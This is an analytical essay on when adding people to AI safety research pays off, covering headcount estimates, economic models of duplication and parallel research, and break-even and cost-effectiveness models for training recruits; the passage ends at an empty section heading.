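# When adding people helps AI safety: the conditions for field-building to pay off

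## What field-building is and what has to hold for it to work

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially the very capable ones companies are trying to build, from causing catastrophic harm. In technical work, researchers look inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers (interpretability), test it for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or design safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against its operators (control). The rest is policy work on laws, standards and international agreements. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours makes the case for the field in five claims: people will likely build advanced AI with long-term goals; such systems may be inclined to seek power; they could succeed in disempowering humanity; people might create them without enough safeguards anyway; and work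 on the problem is tractable and neglected. Field-building starts from the last claim, the only one that concerns the people who do the work.

Field-building is work that increases the number of people in a field or their ability, such as courses, fellowships, events, and career advice. Some funders call it capacity-building. Its counterpart, direct work, is doing the safety research or policy work oneself.

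### How a newcomer gets in, and who pays

Most people begin with a course or a student group. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven, runs online courses on AI safety and has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work in the field full-time, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Many of them would have joined the field anyway. The counterfactual share is the part of a recruit's contribution that would not have happened without the programme. As an illustration, 80,000 Hours guesses that the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join, in which case BlueDot can take credit for about 100 careers.

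The next step is usually a fellowship, a few months of funded work under an experienced mentor. The best-known one for technical research is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which Stanford students started as a part-time project. It has supported several hundred scholars since 2021. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists many such programmes for people outside the usual academic channels, and most of them require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. They are still hard to get into; one policy fellowship drew thousands of applications in a single round.

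After the fellowship, people take a first job, and some years later a minority become research leads, who can choose a research direction and supervise others in pursuing it. The founder of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, was given a book on superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015. He trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work, began safety research on a small grant in 2022, paused his PhD, went through MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo, about eight years after he was given the book. One of the current leaders of MATS moved faster once he was persuaded. He had read LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, in high school, but did not expect very capable AI soon until he came back to the idea around 2020, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. Both stories come from Asya Bergal, a grantmaker who asked people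 she already considered successful how they had got there, so they show that the path exists but are little evidence of how often people who start on it succeed.

Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours are among its biggest grantees. The two fullest public cases for field-building therefore come from its main funder and from 80,000 Hours, which that funder supports. AI companies and governments pay for their own safety staff, and the British government's AI Security Institute is one of the larger employers.

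### How many people there are

The figures of 400 people working full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 come up repeatedly, and both come from the same person's spreadsheets. In a forum thread called *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, the person who made the 2022 count explained that it came with a model in which the number of technical researchers grew by 28% a year, which would have given about 580 people a year and a half later. The thread also cites the 2025 count, which has 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

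The method is to list every known organisation that works on AI safety and guess, from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications, how many full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) it has on the subject. The 2025 list has about 70 technical organisations and somewhat under 50 others. It leaves out most Chinese institutes and academics who do safety work without calling it that. The technical total includes the organisations behind MATS and the shared office Constellation, so it counts some field-builders as technical workers.

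The counts for individual organizations are rough. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 people, but someone who works there would have said 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge went from 4 people in the 2022 list to 25 in the 2025 list, and a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work. So at least some of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical staff comes from a change in who was listed. A second estimate from late 2022, of 400 people with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, gives little independent support because it used the first count as one of its three inputs.

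The field grew from 400 to 1,100 people in three years, or about 40% a year. The technical half grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year. The curves fitted to the 2025 data give 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, but these rates are too low because the model assigns each organisation its present headcount in every year since its founding. For example, it counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards, and so misses any growth within the organisation. 80,000 Hours' figures, which go from "a few dozen" people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, imply more than 50% a year. A rate between 25% and 40% looks defensible for recent years, with the technical side near the bottom of that range.

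AI safety has grown about as fast as machine learning as a whole, judging by the number of distinct authors at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences. The safety headcount grew by a factor of 2.75, while the number of NeurIPS authors grew by a factor of 2.7, from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Carnegie China research reported in the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

No full count for 2026 seems to exist. The closest is a partial count in a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, which ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%. It counted broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug-bounty schemes. OpenAI, Google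 DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but declined to supply their own. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 list.

Growth of 25% to 40% a year would bring the 2025 count to roughly 1,400 to 1,500 people in 2026, on the same narrow definition. That definition probably misses many people. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni hold full-time safety jobs, then either BlueDot has taught most of the field or the field is much larger than 1,100. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at major conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, far more growth than the staff lists can account for. On a wider definition, "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025)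 counted more broadly still and found 20,690 authors on conference papers about AI safety and AI ethics together.

### How the field came to be called talent-constrained

A field is talent-constrained if it lacks people more than it lacks money or ideas. People once disputed whether this was true of AI safety. In 2022, some thought the field was already saturated, and others replied that it had about ten groups of about ten researchers each, while more than 100,000 people were doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

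By then, the argument inside the main funder was about where an hour of a grantmaker's time did the most good. Bergal joined in 2021, split her time between technical grants and capacity-building, and then moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She adds that opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better now than they did then, though she still considers capacity-building "massively underrated".

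By 2026 the claim had become a premise. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) opens by stating that access to technical talent is the bottleneck for AI safety work, then looks for more talent among the staff of IT consultancies. 80,000 Hours is more careful. It reports that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate may be far better than the second-best, and a senior post may stay empty.

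The two versions lead to different recommendations. A bigger introductory course helps if the field is short of people in general. If it is short of people who can already work without supervision, and of mentors for those who cannot, a bigger course means more people waiting to be hired and supervised. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of other kinds. The entire technical workforce in the 2025 count was 600. Even if that count is too low by half, one year's trainees outnumber the people available to hire and supervise them.

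### Why a small field may still not need the next person

The usual reason for counting how many people work on a problem is that work on a neglected problem is worth more. The first researchers take the best questions, so a field with few people should still have good ones left for newcomers. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that newcomers have everything else they need.

A field can be much too small and still gain little from its next recruit. Suppose a problem calls for 5,000 researchers, but the field has only 50 research leads, each able to supervise four people, and 200 juniors already fill those places. Another junior may contribute close to nothing without supervision, or may take an hour a week from a lead who was using it well. Another lead would make room for four more juniors. Comparison with other efforts, such as the Apollo programme and its roughly 400,000 workers,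 can show whether the field is too small, but not whether adding one person to it as it stands would help. That depends on who the person is, what they would work on, who would supervise them and what they would have done otherwise.

Conversely, a crowded field may gain a great deal from one more person who knows something nobody else in it knows. The tiny size of the AI safety field is therefore only weak evidence about the value of another fellowship place, and if fellows struggle to find jobs, that doesn't prove the field is big enough.

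### Five complaints about too many cooks

People who doubt that more recruits will help tend to run several worries together. They are worth separating, because they call for different remedies.

Critics worry that newcomers will duplicate work, because they read the same papers, pick the same popular topic and produce results that someone else was about to produce. Trainees may also overload mentors, since each one takes time from the few people whose own research is most valuable. Standards may fall as programmes admit weaker candidates and reviewers accept weaker papers. The field may drift towards the wrong problems, since people who need a job and a publication will choose questions that give quick results, and enough of them can change what the field regards as its subject. Finally, there may be spillover into capabilities, meaning that part of field-building's effect is to advance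 capabilities research, either because recruits go to work on it or because their ideas prove useful to it.

Better coordination would reduce duplication but do little for mentors. Stricter admission protects standards, but it could make spillover worse, because AI companies most want to hire the strongest researchers and can offer some of them millions of dollars.

80,000 Hours concedes versions of the last three complaints: field-builders may steer people into useless or harmful work, recruits may do a promising job badly, and some people think the field has on balance sped up AI progress. It says it has seen such outcomes but finds them significantly rarer than good ones, mainly because most programmes just prompt people to think harder about their careers. Bergal likewise grants that capacity-building can empower people who make things worse (she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency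 founder) but judges the overall record very positive. These impressions from well-placed observers are some evidence about whether individual recruits turn out well. They are much weaker evidence about drift or spillover, which could damage the field even if nearly every recruit reports a satisfying career.

### Five conditions

The complaints imply conditions that must hold for added people to speed up progress. Timing is another condition, because even an excellent recruit can arrive too late.

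- *Enough time before the critical period*, the stretch in which companies and governments make the decisive choices about very capable AI. This fails if a student starts a five-year doctorate and the choices fall in year three.
- *Maintained quality.* This fails if a programme triples its intake, its reviewers can no longer check the work closely, and other researchers build on results that are wrong.
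- *Capacity to absorb newcomers*, or absorptive capacity: the number whom the field can supervise, employ and put to good use in a given time. This fails if thirty capable fellows finish a programme and compete for three posts.
- *Recruits of high potential*, meaning people likely to develop research taste, which is skill at choosing the questions and experiments worth the time. This fails if a course fills with diligent students who can carry out any project except one they have to think of themselves.
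- *Complementarity*: new work makes existing work more valuable, or covers a gap in it, instead of repeating it. This fails if a twentieth team builds a test for a behaviour that nineteen teams already measure, while nobody works on protecting the models from theft.

The conditions can conflict. A programme that wants results before an imminent critical period will favour people who can contribute at once, and those are often the experienced researchers the field already needs as supervisors. A programme that invests in complementarity by training people for a neglected speciality may find that no organisation has a job for them yet. The five conditions also don't cover spillover. A recruit can arrive early, do excellent work, find a good supervisor and fill a gap, then move to a team that makes models more powerful. Anyone estimating the value of field-building has to subtract that loss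 separately.

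## Models of how research output changes with the number of researchers

Of the five complaints about adding people, economists have studied duplication the longest. They trace much of the long-run growth in incomes to new ideas, so they need a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers produces them. Recent work still builds on the one from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

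rate of new ideas = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas, and θ (theta) is a constant for the general productivity of research. λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, is the exponent that sets how much output rises with headcount. φ (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if earlier results give researchers more to build on, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. *Growth and Ideas* (2004), a later survey by Jones, compares the negative case to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

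Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas produced in a year if λ = 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ = 0.75 and 41% if λ = 0.5. Jones gives duplicated work as the reason to expect λ to be below 1. One more researcher adds λ times what the average researcher produces, so at λ = 0.5 the next recruit adds half the average.

There seems to be no published estimate of λ for AI safety. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows any value up to 1 and calls λ a potential "parallelization penalty", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises research effort to the same exponent. The shape of the formula matters at least as much as the value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a variant in which progress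 depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that variant, doubling the number of researchers from 1,100 to 2,200 would raise the rate of progress by only about 10%.

Researchers also need other resources, such as computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore combines labour with computing power before applying λ, using an "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.5 and both inputs carry equal weight, doubling the number of researchers while computing power stays fixed raises effective research effort by 33%, and no number of researchers can more than double it. The same formula can model a field in which junior researchers wait for research leads, with supervisors' time in place of computing power.

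φ matters more over long periods. In *Growth and Ideas*, the stock of ideas eventually depends on research input raised to the power λ/(1 − φ). The economy-wide values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4) imply that a permanent doubling of researchers eventually leaves the stock of ideas 24% larger than it would have been. A young field may well have a positive φ, since its first good tools speed up everything after them, and in that case early recruits are worth more than their own results.

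### When weaker recruits lower the total

The formula above treats all researchers as equally good. *Growth and Ideas* instead measures research input as headcount times average skill. This gives a simple way to test the worry that recruitment dilutes a field. If total output is headcount times average skill, it falls only when average skill falls by a larger factor than headcount rises. A field that doubles in size while average skill drops 30% produces 1.4 times as much as before. If average skill drops 60%, it produces 0.8 times as much.

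If a field doubles in size, average output per researcher can fall by 60% only if the newcomers reduce total output. Suppose each existing researcher would produce one unit without them. A 30% fall in the average means that each newcomer adds 0.4 units to the total, while a 60% fall means that each subtracts 0.2 units, for instance by publishing wrong results that others build on or by taking up experienced researchers' time. Newcomers who merely achieve little lower the average but not the total. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether dilution is making experienced researchers less productive, so their output has to be measured separately.

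Duplication makes the test stricter if it depends on the number of people and not on their skill. Output is then average quality times L^λ. At λ = 0.5, the field that doubled and lost 30% of its average quality produces 0.99 times what it did before, so recruiting did not raise output. This could happen if weaker newcomers take questions that stronger people would have answered better. A doubling breaks even if average quality falls by 50% at λ = 1, about 40% at λ = 0.75 and 29% at λ = 0.5.

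### Many attempts at once

Some research is a search in which most attempts fail and one success is enough. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, began with the simplest case, where attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2%, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of success and 100 attempts give 87%. The second 50 attempts add only 23 percentage points, but they are still worth making if success matters enough.

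The result depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose every attempt relies on the same assumption, such as that future models will reason in text people can read, and this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Any single attempt still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 44% with 50 attempts, 49% with 100, and 50% with ten thousand. If the 100 attempts are split evenly between two unrelated assumptions of this kind, the chance rises to 68%.

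Scherer thought organisations were prone to this mistake. He wrote that when they run several approaches side by side, all of them tend to stay close to the line the organisation's professional leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat-sink designs for protecting missiles as they re-enter the atmosphere. A field whose recruits all take the same course could have the same problem, even if it is not a single organisation.

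Even independent research projects can duplicate each other. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) simulated projects as darts landing at random on a board of 100 cells, each with a payoff for the first hit only. Out of 100 darts, about 36 landed in a cell that had already been hit.

You can calculate λ from the same board. On average, 50 random darts cover about 40 cells, 100 cover 63 and 200 cover 87. Going from 50 to 100 darts raises coverage by 60%, which gives a λ of about 0.68, while going from 100 to 200 raises it by 37%, which gives a λ of about 0.45. So λ needn't be constant. It falls as researchers answer more of a fixed set of questions, and it would rise again if someone found a new set.

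Some duplication is useful, because a second team that repeats a safety test also checks the first team's result. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues more generally that overlapping efforts raise the chance of success, although competing firms may duplicate too much. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones summarises a model he built with John Williams that includes both duplication and the benefits that researchers give to others. They found that an economy typically does too little research, with exceptions only when duplication was strong and interest rates were high at the same time. This result concerns private firms, which capture only part of the value of their discoveries, but it shows that duplication alone doesn't prove there are too many researchers.

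Running everything at once has another cost, which is that the first attempt can't teach the second anything. Scherer's 2011 paper works through an example from the economist Richard Nelson about developing a fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million and shows after 20 months whether the design is a good one, which happens 40% of the time. Building two prototypes at once leads to an expected total cost of $88 million and an expected 50.8 months to the finished plane. Building up to three in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, costs $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. (*AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with AI agents, which improved faster in parallel at about three times the cost.)

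The case for parallel work is stronger when an early success is more valuable. But in Scherer's simulations, splitting the attempts into two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all in parallel, while third and fourth rounds added little. A funder could similarly back a first group of projects and wait for the results before choosing a second.

Sometimes progress depends on how good the best result or the best researcher is, so one success isn't enough. How much the best of n improves as n grows depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common extreme values are. Jones summarises a 2023 article in which he proves a theorem about this relationship. If talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people would score about 138 on average and the best of 200 about 141. If talent followed a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution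 with a tail exponent of 2, doubling the number of people would raise the typical best score by 41%.

Commercial innovation looks closer to the heavy-tailed case. In the samples Scherer cites, the most profitable 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits. I expect safety research to be uneven too, but commercial profits are poor evidence of how uneven it is.

The gain from a larger pool also requires that the second hundred people come from the same distribution of ability as the first. If the most able people tend to join early, the second hundred are less likely to include the best researcher.

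### Work that more people cannot shorten

Some research steps have to wait for others. Suppose a team trains a model to deceive, checks whether safety training removes the behaviour, and uses the result to design its next experiment. A new colleague can't design that experiment until the check is finished. Serial time is the research time that adding people can't shorten because steps depend on earlier ones. If a share s of a task is serial and n workers divide the rest evenly, the task takes s + (1 − s)/n of the time one worker would need, a formula known in computer science as Amdahl's law. With s = 30%, four workers need 47.5% of the original time, ten need 37% and a hundred need just under 31%, and the time stays above 30% however many workers are added.

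This is still optimistic, because it leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that on large software projects this time can cancel the gain from extra workers. Someone has to train each newcomer, and if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 channels of communication. Three people have 3 channels, ten have 45 and twenty have 190.

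Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks, who admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously", drew the law from cases like the following. Three programmers have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two do two person-months of work. At least seven person-months are then left for five people with one month to go, and the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined.

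The example depends on how little time is left. With another year to go, the two recruits would easily have made up for the month spent training them. Brooks's law is therefore mainly a warning about recruiting close to a deadline.

The number of communication channels also depends on how people organise themselves. On IBM's Operating System/360, Brooks and his colleagues wanted every programmer to see all the material, in a workbook that grew to over 10,000 pages. Brooks (1995) later conceded in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that programmers work better when they don't have to know the insides of one another's modules, and he praised small teams that control their own schedules. A single team of 100 people has 4,950 possible channels, while ten teams of ten have 495 if one representative from each team talks to the other representatives. People in AI safety already work in more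 than 100 organisations, so Brooks's law is a bigger concern for one mentor's group than for the field as a whole.

### Good papers that nobody finds

A field can produce more good work while each reader sees less of it. Suppose it publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them good, and then expands to 300 papers, 40 of them good. Someone who reads 50 papers a year at random would find about 10 good ones before the expansion and about 7 after it.

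If the number of readers also triples, each good paper has as many readers as before. But people who need an overview, such as a research lead choosing a direction or a civil servant drafting a safety standard, still lose out.

A perfect filter would reverse the result, because the reader would find all 20 good papers in the smaller field and all 40 in the larger one. An imperfect filter can also reverse it. If the filter flags 80% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones, a reader who starts with the flagged papers finds about 17 good papers in the smaller field and 28 in the larger one. But if it instead flags 40% of the weak papers, the reader finds 16 good papers in the smaller field and 12 in the larger one, so growth again makes the reader worse off. Filtering also takes work, often from the same experienced researchers who supervise newcomers.

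### Ryan Kidd's case for more research leads

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, made a case for field-building that relies on several of these mechanisms in a May 2023 memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023). Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kidd proposed for discussion that more of this research should happen in parallel, that a shortage of good research leads is the main obstacle, and that mentorship alongside a cohort of peers is the best way to train more of them.

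Kidd has several reasons for wanting more parallel work. Very capable AI may arrive soon, so the existing teams may not have enough time to do the work in sequence. The field has no settled paradigm and needs more plans, preferably ones that would fail for different reasons. New funders will be looking for technical leaders and may pick worse ones if the field can't supply good ones. Organisations that outgrow their capacity to manage research also dilute their vision, so he would rather have many small ones.

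Scherer's models support the argument from urgency, up to a point. If a result requires six years of experiments that each depend on the last, forty teams can't get it in two years, but having more teams raises the chance that one finds a shorter route. The argument for plans that fail in different ways is stronger. Such plans account for the difference between 49% and 68% in the example above, but this gain comes from spreading people across different assumptions, which doesn't happen automatically when people are added.

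The weakest point in Kidd's argument is that recognising a working plan is harder than producing more plans. Parallel search helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and Kidd himself says that alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with most sciences. If people judge plans poorly, some of the extra plans will go unused, like the unread papers. His answer is that a research lead should "own" a threat model, an account of how AI could cause harm, and use it to judge whether the work is still useful as AI changes. That helps the lead steer a project, but it doesn't help a funder decide which of two leads is right.

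Kidd gives four examples to support the claim that leads are the bottleneck. Redwood Research shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. Few people had founded alignment organisations despite wide interest. Anthropic was hiring heavily, but its safety teams were still small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after a long hiring freeze, hired five people immediately after one researcher joined.

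The last episode is the best evidence, because five jobs followed the arrival of one lead. The Anthropic example is weaker, since a company may keep its safety teams small because it has other priorities. The example is also dated, given how many safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic in 2026.

Kidd adds that research contributors, who carry out projects under a lead, are easier to train. Their bootcamps need machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, and don't take up alignment researchers' time. He calls contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, which seems to mean that contributors speed up a project while leads make it possible to start another. The serial-time formula supports this. If 30% of a project is serial, going from four contributors to eight cuts its duration from 47.5% to about 39% of the time one person would need. Giving the four extra contributors their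 own lead would let the field run two projects, which is a better use of them provided the second project doesn't repeat the first.

Mentorship makes that proviso harder to meet. Kidd wants trainees to absorb their mentors' picture of the problem, which saves them from predictable mistakes but also passes on the mentors' assumptions. He anticipates this and advises trainees to "Download, but don't defer". Some do think independently, and he points out that MATS scholars have usefully criticised several of their mentors' agendas. How many trainees go on to work from different assumptions is a separate question, as is whether there are enough mentors to train them, which depends on what employers and programmes can supply.

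### What one would have to measure

Estimating λ for AI safety would require several years of data on headcount and useful results. Even then, duplication is hard to tell apart from the exhaustion of easy questions, because both reduce output per researcher as a field grows. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which writes 1 − φ as β, starts from an estimate of β = 3.1 that assumes λ = 1, but uses β = 2.4 when it sets λ at 0.75. The ratio of β to λ is almost the same in both cases, and steady growth reveals only that ratio. But a funder deciding whether to support another recruit needs to know λ itself, because the recruit adds as much as an average researcher if λ is 1 and only three-quarters as much if λ is 0.75. Comparing subfields that grew at different speeds would help, as would counting how often two groups publish nearly the same result within a few months.

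Testing for dilution requires data on experienced researchers' output before and after they take on trainees, and on the hours they spend supervising. Researchers could help estimate the serial share by keeping project diaries that note when they were waiting for a result and when another person would have helped. To test the filter, experts could rate a random sample of papers without knowing which ones the conferences and newsletters had picked. Correlation may be the easiest to study, since someone could list the assumptions each research agenda depends on and count how many agendas would fail together.

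For a narrow task, such as finding a way to detect one known type of deception, past attempts give some idea of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For alignment as a whole there are no past successes to count, so the 2% used here is only an illustration, and a funder who needs a real figure will have to rely on judgement.

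## Models of timing: recruiting others or doing the research oneself

People who can train research leads could usually do research instead. The standard reason for training others is the multiplier argument, which Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving sets out in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). You can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, you have nearly doubled your lifetime impact. A year of recruiting that brings in several people would achieve even more.

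Bergal calls this the naive case, because it depends on how good your own work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are. Her evidence on persuasion is mainly surveys in which people in the field credited programmes her team funds. She also claims that many marginal hires (the last people an organisation adds) at larger safety organisations, including Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help start a field-building organisation and would do more good that way. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, so this is an informed intuition from someone who funds field-building. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her that people who can do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many can.

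The multiplier argument also leaves out dates. A friend's forty-year career counts for much less if the critical period ends in three years.

### A break-even model

Suppose T years remain in which safety research can still affect the outcome. A researcher can do research for all of them, or spend the first year recruiting k people and then return to research. Four more quantities matter:

- c, the counterfactual share of each recruit's contribution
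- q, the quality of a recruit's work relative to the recruiter's
- d, the training lag, in years
- m, the mentoring each recruit needs, in years of an experienced researcher's time

Each recruit has T − 1 − d useful years, and the recruiter has given up one. Recruiting therefore comes out ahead if

k[cq(T − 1 − d) − m] > 1

This example uses the illustrative values k = 3, c = 0.5, q = 0.6, d = 1 and m = 0.2. With three years left, each recruit has one useful year, which counts for 0.3 of a year after multiplying by c and q. Subtracting 0.2 for mentoring leaves 0.1, so three recruits add 0.3 of a year, and doing the research oneself is better. With five years left, they add 2.1 years, and recruiting is better. The two options break even at about 3.8 years.

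In general, the break-even point is T = 1 + d + (1/k + m)/(cq). The values below show how far it moves when one input is twice as bad or twice as good.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even if twice as bad | Break-even if twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual share (c) | 0.5 | 5.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Relative quality (q) | 0.6 | 5.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Number of recruits (k) | 3 | 4.9 years | 3.2 years |
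| Training lag (d) | 1 year | 4.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Mentoring cost (m) | 0.2 years | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |

The counterfactual share and relative quality matter most, and the counterfactual share is harder to observe. If it were 10%, as 80,000 Hours guesses for BlueDot's courses, the break-even point would be almost 11 years. A course can make up for a low share by reaching far more than three people for each year of staff time. When time is very short, the lag matters most, because the break-even point can't fall below 1 + d, however many recruits there are or how good they are. In the example, each recruit is a net loss if fewer than about 2.7 years remain, so a bigger programme would do more damage.

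A single counterfactual share also doesn't distinguish people who would never have joined from people who would have joined later. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that being around people at Oxford who thought about AI safety may have sped her up by about six months. For someone like her, the gain is a fixed length of time, however far away the critical period is. Bringing three people forward by a year would be worth 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.2 years, just enough to justify the effort, but bringing them forward by six months would be worth only 0.3 years, which is not enough at any T.

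The model may also overstate how much research is lost when someone recruits instead. It assumes that a year away from research loses a full year of work, but an employer who can't hire one candidate will often hire the next. If the next candidate would have done 80% as well, only 0.2 of a year is lost, and the break-even point falls from 3.8 years to 2.9. This supports Bergal's claim about marginal hires, as long as they are that easy to replace. When a senior post would otherwise stay empty, the loss is close to a full year.

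Duplication of work mostly cancels out when comparing recruiting with doing research, because it lowers the value of the recruiter's research as well as the recruits'. Some research has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to do research now rather than recruit, since this year's result can shape next year's experiment.

Nobody knows T, and a median estimate isn't enough to decide whether to recruit. Suppose T is either two years or ten. Recruiting loses 1.6 years of research in the two-year case (the recruiter's own year plus 0.6 years of mentoring) and gains 5.6 in the ten-year case. Recruiting therefore yields more research in expectation unless the chance of the two-year case exceeds 78%. That threshold is lower for someone who thinks a year of research is worth much more if AI arrives soon.

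### The quality-adjusted research year

A more detailed model dates from July 2023. It was built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, with high-level guidance from Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the model to student programmes and measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

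One QARY is a year of full-time research that a scientist of average ability in machine learning does now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's year counts a tenth as much. For each participant, the model multiplies the factors together and adds up the result over 60 years:

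QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work from year 2 to year 60, and the programme leads them to work on robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

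This example leaves out discounting, which has a large effect. The full model treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, mainly because early work can influence a small field more. A student entering the third year of university might finish a PhD in about eight years, and a year of research at that point would count for a sixth of a year today. People who think that safety research needs more advanced models to study may prefer the opposite assumption. If research became 20% more valuable each year, that same year would count for more than four years today.

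| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1 million before adjusting for productivity, attrition and time | QARYs per $1 million after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
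| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | – | 35 |
| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | – | 170 |

The adjustments cut the Atlas Fellowship's result about 70-fold. They cut the student group's result only about 20-fold, because the group includes PhD students who can start sooner. On these figures, stipends do better than paying a scientist directly, the student group does slightly worse, and the summer course and Atlas do much worse.

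The comparison with direct funding generously assumes that the funder can pick a scientist with ten times the average ability. If the scientist were average, the grant would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars, less than every student programme except Atlas. In the comments, a reader who checked the published code couldn't find the source of the tenfold figure.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its inputs as second-hand guesses that people made after "a short moment of thought". The organisers of Atlas were too busy to check the inputs for their programme. Switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change the estimated impact a thousandfold. The model also counts only technical research, so it leaves out the value of a recruit who goes into policy. It values staff time at average wages, which is too low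 if the staff are scarce mentors. Its ranking of programmes is more useful than its absolute figures, though even the ranking depends on the Center for AI Safety's views about which topics are relevant.

The same approach produced much higher estimates for events aimed at people who already do research. It valued a $5,200 social event at the NeurIPS conference at 29,000 QARYs per million dollars. It's hard to believe that one evening produced the equivalent of 150 years of research, but it makes sense that such events would have higher estimates, since professionals need less training and can change topic at once.

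With the 20% discount, recruiting no longer breaks even in the example for T = 5. If the recruits train in year two and work in years three to five, the work they add falls from 2.1 years to 0.93, slightly less than the recruiter gave up. However, a steady discount doesn't represent a deadline well, because it gives some value to a doctorate that takes eight years even if the critical period ends in five.

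### What the forecasts date

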